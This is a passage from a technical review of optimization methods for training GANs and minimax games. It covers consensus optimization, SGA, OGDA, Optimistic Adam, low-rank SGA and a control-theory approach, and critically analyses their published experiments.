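In the replication, CGD also failed on f = 3xy with η = 0.2 from starting points on the line y = 5x/3, while LCGD converged. In exact arithmetic, CGD converges from these points too. Its first step takes x to zero and leaves y unchanged, which reduces the distance to the solution at the origin by 14%. But on that step the right-hand side of the linear system for the y-player's move is zero, so a solver that measures its error relative to the right-hand side would divide zero by zero. The failure probably comes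 from the implementation, not the update rule.

### What RMSProp does to the corrections

An adaptive optimizer multiplies each weight's step by a factor of its own. Let E be the diagonal matrix of these positive factors, and suppose that they are nearly constant close to a resting point. For a rule that steps along Mv, the matrix to test is then EMJ instead of MJ. It has the same eigenvalues as E^½MJE^½, and for any real vector w other than zero

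```
wᵀ E^½ MJ E^½ w  =  uᵀ MJ u        with u = E^½ w
```

The convergence proofs for consensus optimization and SGA show that the right-hand side is positive at a local Nash equilibrium where J is invertible; for SGA, γ must also be below 4/κ. All eigenvalues of EMJ therefore have positive real parts, so both rules still converge locally with fixed scaling if η is small enough.

Scaling the update changes which step sizes are safe. On f = xy with γ = 10, the consensus optimization update is about ten times as long as v, and without an optimizer the method diverges once η exceeds 0.2. RMSProp divides out the extra length, so a large γ mainly turns the update towards the solution without making the steps much longer. This may be why γ = 10 worked in the eight-cluster test but slowed or destabilised training in the small GAN that Nie and Patel studied.

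In a supplement, Mescheder and colleagues analyse a simplified optimizer that uses one scale for all weights:

```
step  =  η v / √(β + ε)        β = running average of ‖v‖²
```

With exact gradients, β falls to zero as the players approach a resting point, so the effective step size there is η/√ε. For η = 0.0001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this is 1, which is 10,000 times η. With mini-batches, noise keeps β above zero, so the amount of noise determines the effective step size. The step size limits for OGDA, SGA and CGD in simple games therefore cannot be compared directly with the step sizes in these tests.

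### A Gaussian in 75 dimensions

A generator can cover every cluster in the data and still not learn the data's shape. One experiment with SGA tested this on a single 75-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Mode collapse in the usual sense cannot occur there because the data has only one cluster.

The covariance matrix of the generated samples should match the true one, whose 75 eigenvalues are all 1. With plain gradients and RMSProp, the generator learned roughly one eigenvalue and left the other 74 close to zero, so its samples lay almost on a line. With SGA, all 75 eigenvalues were between 0.6 and 1.5.

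This test is more informative than the clusters because it gives a number for every direction, and it is the clearest result in favour of SGA on a network. But the published comparison includes no other correction, so it cannot show whether leaving out the pure term mattered.

### Consensus optimization on pictures

Mescheder and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They started from DC-GAN, a standard convolutional design, and removed parts added to make training easier, mainly batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of the current batch.

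Mescheder and colleagues compared consensus optimization without batch normalisation to alternating GDA with it on CIFAR-10, using the inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the samples are. With three convolutional layers, the two methods learned at a similar rate and consensus optimization reached a slightly higher final score. With four layers, its lead was much larger. The players' losses stayed almost constant under consensus optimization but fluctuated strongly under alternating GDA. They acknowledge that the local theory does not explain the constant losses.

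A wider test covered four designs:

- the original DC-GAN, with batch normalisation
- the same network without batch normalisation
- a version that also has the same number of filters in every layer
- a version that also uses the original generator loss, whose gradient can vanish

Consensus optimization trained the last three designs but struggled with the original DC-GAN. The variant that penalises only the discriminator's loss trained the original DC-GAN successfully. On another design, with residual connections and no batch normalisation, simultaneous GDA failed completely, alternating GDA produced repetitive samples that kept changing, and consensus optimization produced convincing images.

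The method could train networks that GDA could not, but it was not a safe replacement for GDA on networks that already trained well. It also needed different settings for similar networks: in the experiments on step size, Mescheder and colleagues used γ = 0.1 with three convolutional layers and γ = 10 with four.

### OGDA on Wasserstein GANs

Daskalakis and colleagues tested OGDA on Wasserstein GANs, where the discriminator can give each sample any real number as a score, and f is the average score of the real samples minus that of the generated ones. Wasserstein GAN theory requires the score to change by at most 1 per unit of distance between samples. In practice, people either clip the discriminator's weights or add a penalty that pushes the slope of the score towards 1.

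Their smallest example is exactly bilinear. The generator shifts a cloud of random points by x to match data with mean m = (3, 4), and the discriminator scores a sample s as yᵀs, so that

```
f(x, y)  =  yᵀ(m − x)
```

GDA circled the solution x = m, y = 0, while OGDA converged to it and stayed close with batches of reasonable size. Momentum, gradient penalties and up to fifteen discriminator steps per generator step made GDA's circles smaller but did not eliminate them.

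Including the gradient penalty makes that comparison unfair, because the penalised game has no stationary point and OGDA could not have converged in it either. The penalty subtracts λ(‖y‖ − 1)² from f, which pushes the length of y towards 1, but the generator stops moving only when y = 0.

The larger experiment used DNA sequences. Sequences with the same biological function often follow a simple distribution in which each position has its own probabilities for the four nucleotides. Daskalakis and colleagues drew 40,000 sequences of length six from such a distribution and trained small convolutional GANs on 90% of them. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure how far the generator's distribution was from it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal.

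This study had the most careful design of the early tests. It trained 50 models from different random starts for each optimizer and step size. The baselines were GDA with and without momentum, Nesterov momentum, and Adagrad, another adaptive optimizer. The study selected models both by the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data and by taking the last epoch.

OGDA had a lower divergence than the GDA variants under the first criterion. Optimistic Adam, a new combination of OGDA and Adam, had the best result under the second. OGDA also did better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five, which supports the argument that optimism needs a predictable opponent. However, the task is tiny, with only 4,096 possible sequences and a pattern fully described by 18 free probabilities.

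### Why Optimistic Adam may not be optimistic

Daskalakis and colleagues compared Adam with Optimistic Adam on CIFAR-10. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step reached higher inception scores than Adam with either one or five. They confirmed its lead over the better of the two Adam versions in 35 runs of 30 epochs each. All methods used the same step size, 0.0001, and the same averaging weights.

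Those averaging weights undermine the explanation. Adam does not step along the current gradient g but along a running average, here called a, to which each new gradient contributes a share 1 − β₁. Optimistic Adam extrapolates this average instead of the gradient. The experiment used β₁ = 0.5, so

```
a(now)                  =  ½ a(before) + ½ g(now)
2 a(now) − a(before)    =  g(now)
```

Apart from two small differences, the extrapolation exactly cancels the averaging and leaves the current gradient, so Optimistic Adam in this test was Adam with its momentum switched off. The first difference is that Adam corrects the average for its start at zero, which matters only for the first few steps. The second is that the scale Adam applies to each weight's update changes a little from step to step.

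On f = αxy with small steps and a fixed scale, the change in squared distance from the solution per step is approximately

| Rule | Change in squared distance, as a fraction |
|---|---|
| Adam, β₁ = 0.5 | +3η²α² |
| Optimistic Adam, β₁ = 0.5 | +η²α² |
| GDA | +η²α² |
| OGDA | −η²α² |

Averaging gradients makes each player respond to even older positions of its opponent, which triples GDA's outward drift. Optimistic Adam removes that extra delay but does not look ahead. With small steps, it spirals inwards only if β₁ is below ⅓.

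The higher scores on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from dropping momentum, which Gidel and colleagues also found harmful in bilinear games. Comparing against ordinary Adam at β₁ = 0 would settle this. The DNA results for plain OGDA avoid this problem because that version extrapolates the gradients themselves.

### Low-rank SGA on pictures and words

More recent work has tested versions of SGA that need less computation. Vater and colleagues trained a small model inspired by CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with text. One network turns a picture of a handwritten digit into four numbers, and another does the same for the digit's name, such as "seven". Normally both networks minimise the sum of two losses, one for finding the right word for a picture and one for finding the right picture for a word. Here each network minimised a different one of these losses, which makes training a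 game, though the networks barely compete.

The experiment compared exact SGA with the low-rank version on 640 pictures, 384 of them used for training. Both ran for 150 epochs at three step sizes, with several random starts.

| η | Picture-to-word test loss, exact / low-rank | Word-to-picture test loss, exact / low-rank | Seconds per epoch, exact / low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.34 / 2.40 | 2.51 / 2.49 | 207 / 0.19 |
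| 0.001 | 2.08 / 2.17 | 2.22 / 2.32 | 209 / 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 2.87 / 2.87 | 2.77 / 2.76 | 205 / 0.21 |

The low-rank version was about a thousand times as fast as exact SGA, with similar losses. Most of the time difference comes from writing out the mixed blocks in exact SGA. Vater and colleagues did this to isolate the computation that their estimates replace.

The similar losses are also weak evidence that the estimates are good. The correction weight was γ = η/100, so it never exceeded 0.0001. At that value, A would have to stretch v by a factor of 100 for the correction to reach 1% of the length of v. Both methods were probably very close to plain gradient steps, which the test did not include as a baseline. If the test batches held 16 pairs, as the training batches did, random guessing would give a loss of about 2.77, so the networks had learned almost nothing at the smallest step size.

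### Adding a controller

In October 2026, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, proposed stabilising GANs with control theory. Like Mescheder and colleagues, they trace the trouble to the eigenvalues of J, but their remedy does not use second derivatives in the update. They describe the players as moving bodies and add a force that brakes them:

```
change in velocity  =  change under plain gradient flow  −  λ × velocity  +  coupling
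```

The coupling links each variable of one player to the other player's variable with the same index. The main theorem is that the velocity falls to zero exponentially fast, whatever the signs of the curvatures, if λ is more than twice as large as every block of second derivatives near the equilibrium.

Players that stop moving have not necessarily reached a solution, however. Suppose they start with the velocity of plain gradient flow and there is no coupling. Adding up the changes over time then gives

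```
velocity  =  −v  −  λ (z − z₀)
```

This is gradient flow with the same pull towards the starting point z₀ as in anchored GDA, but the pull doesn't weaken over time. On f = xy with λ = 3 and a start at (1, 0), the players stop at (0.9, 0.3), which is 95% of their original distance from the solution. Adding the coupling moves the stopping point, but the players still don't reach the solution unless they start there.

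The experimental results are better than this calculation would lead us to expect. On the Dirac-GAN, the baseline circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, while the controlled players spiral in to it. The discrete algorithm must therefore do something that the equations with a constant brake do not. Luo and colleagues also report less oscillation and faster convergence on Gaussian clusters, on spiral-shaped data, and on StyleGAN2-ADA, a high-resolution image generator far larger than the networks in the early tests of the four corrections.
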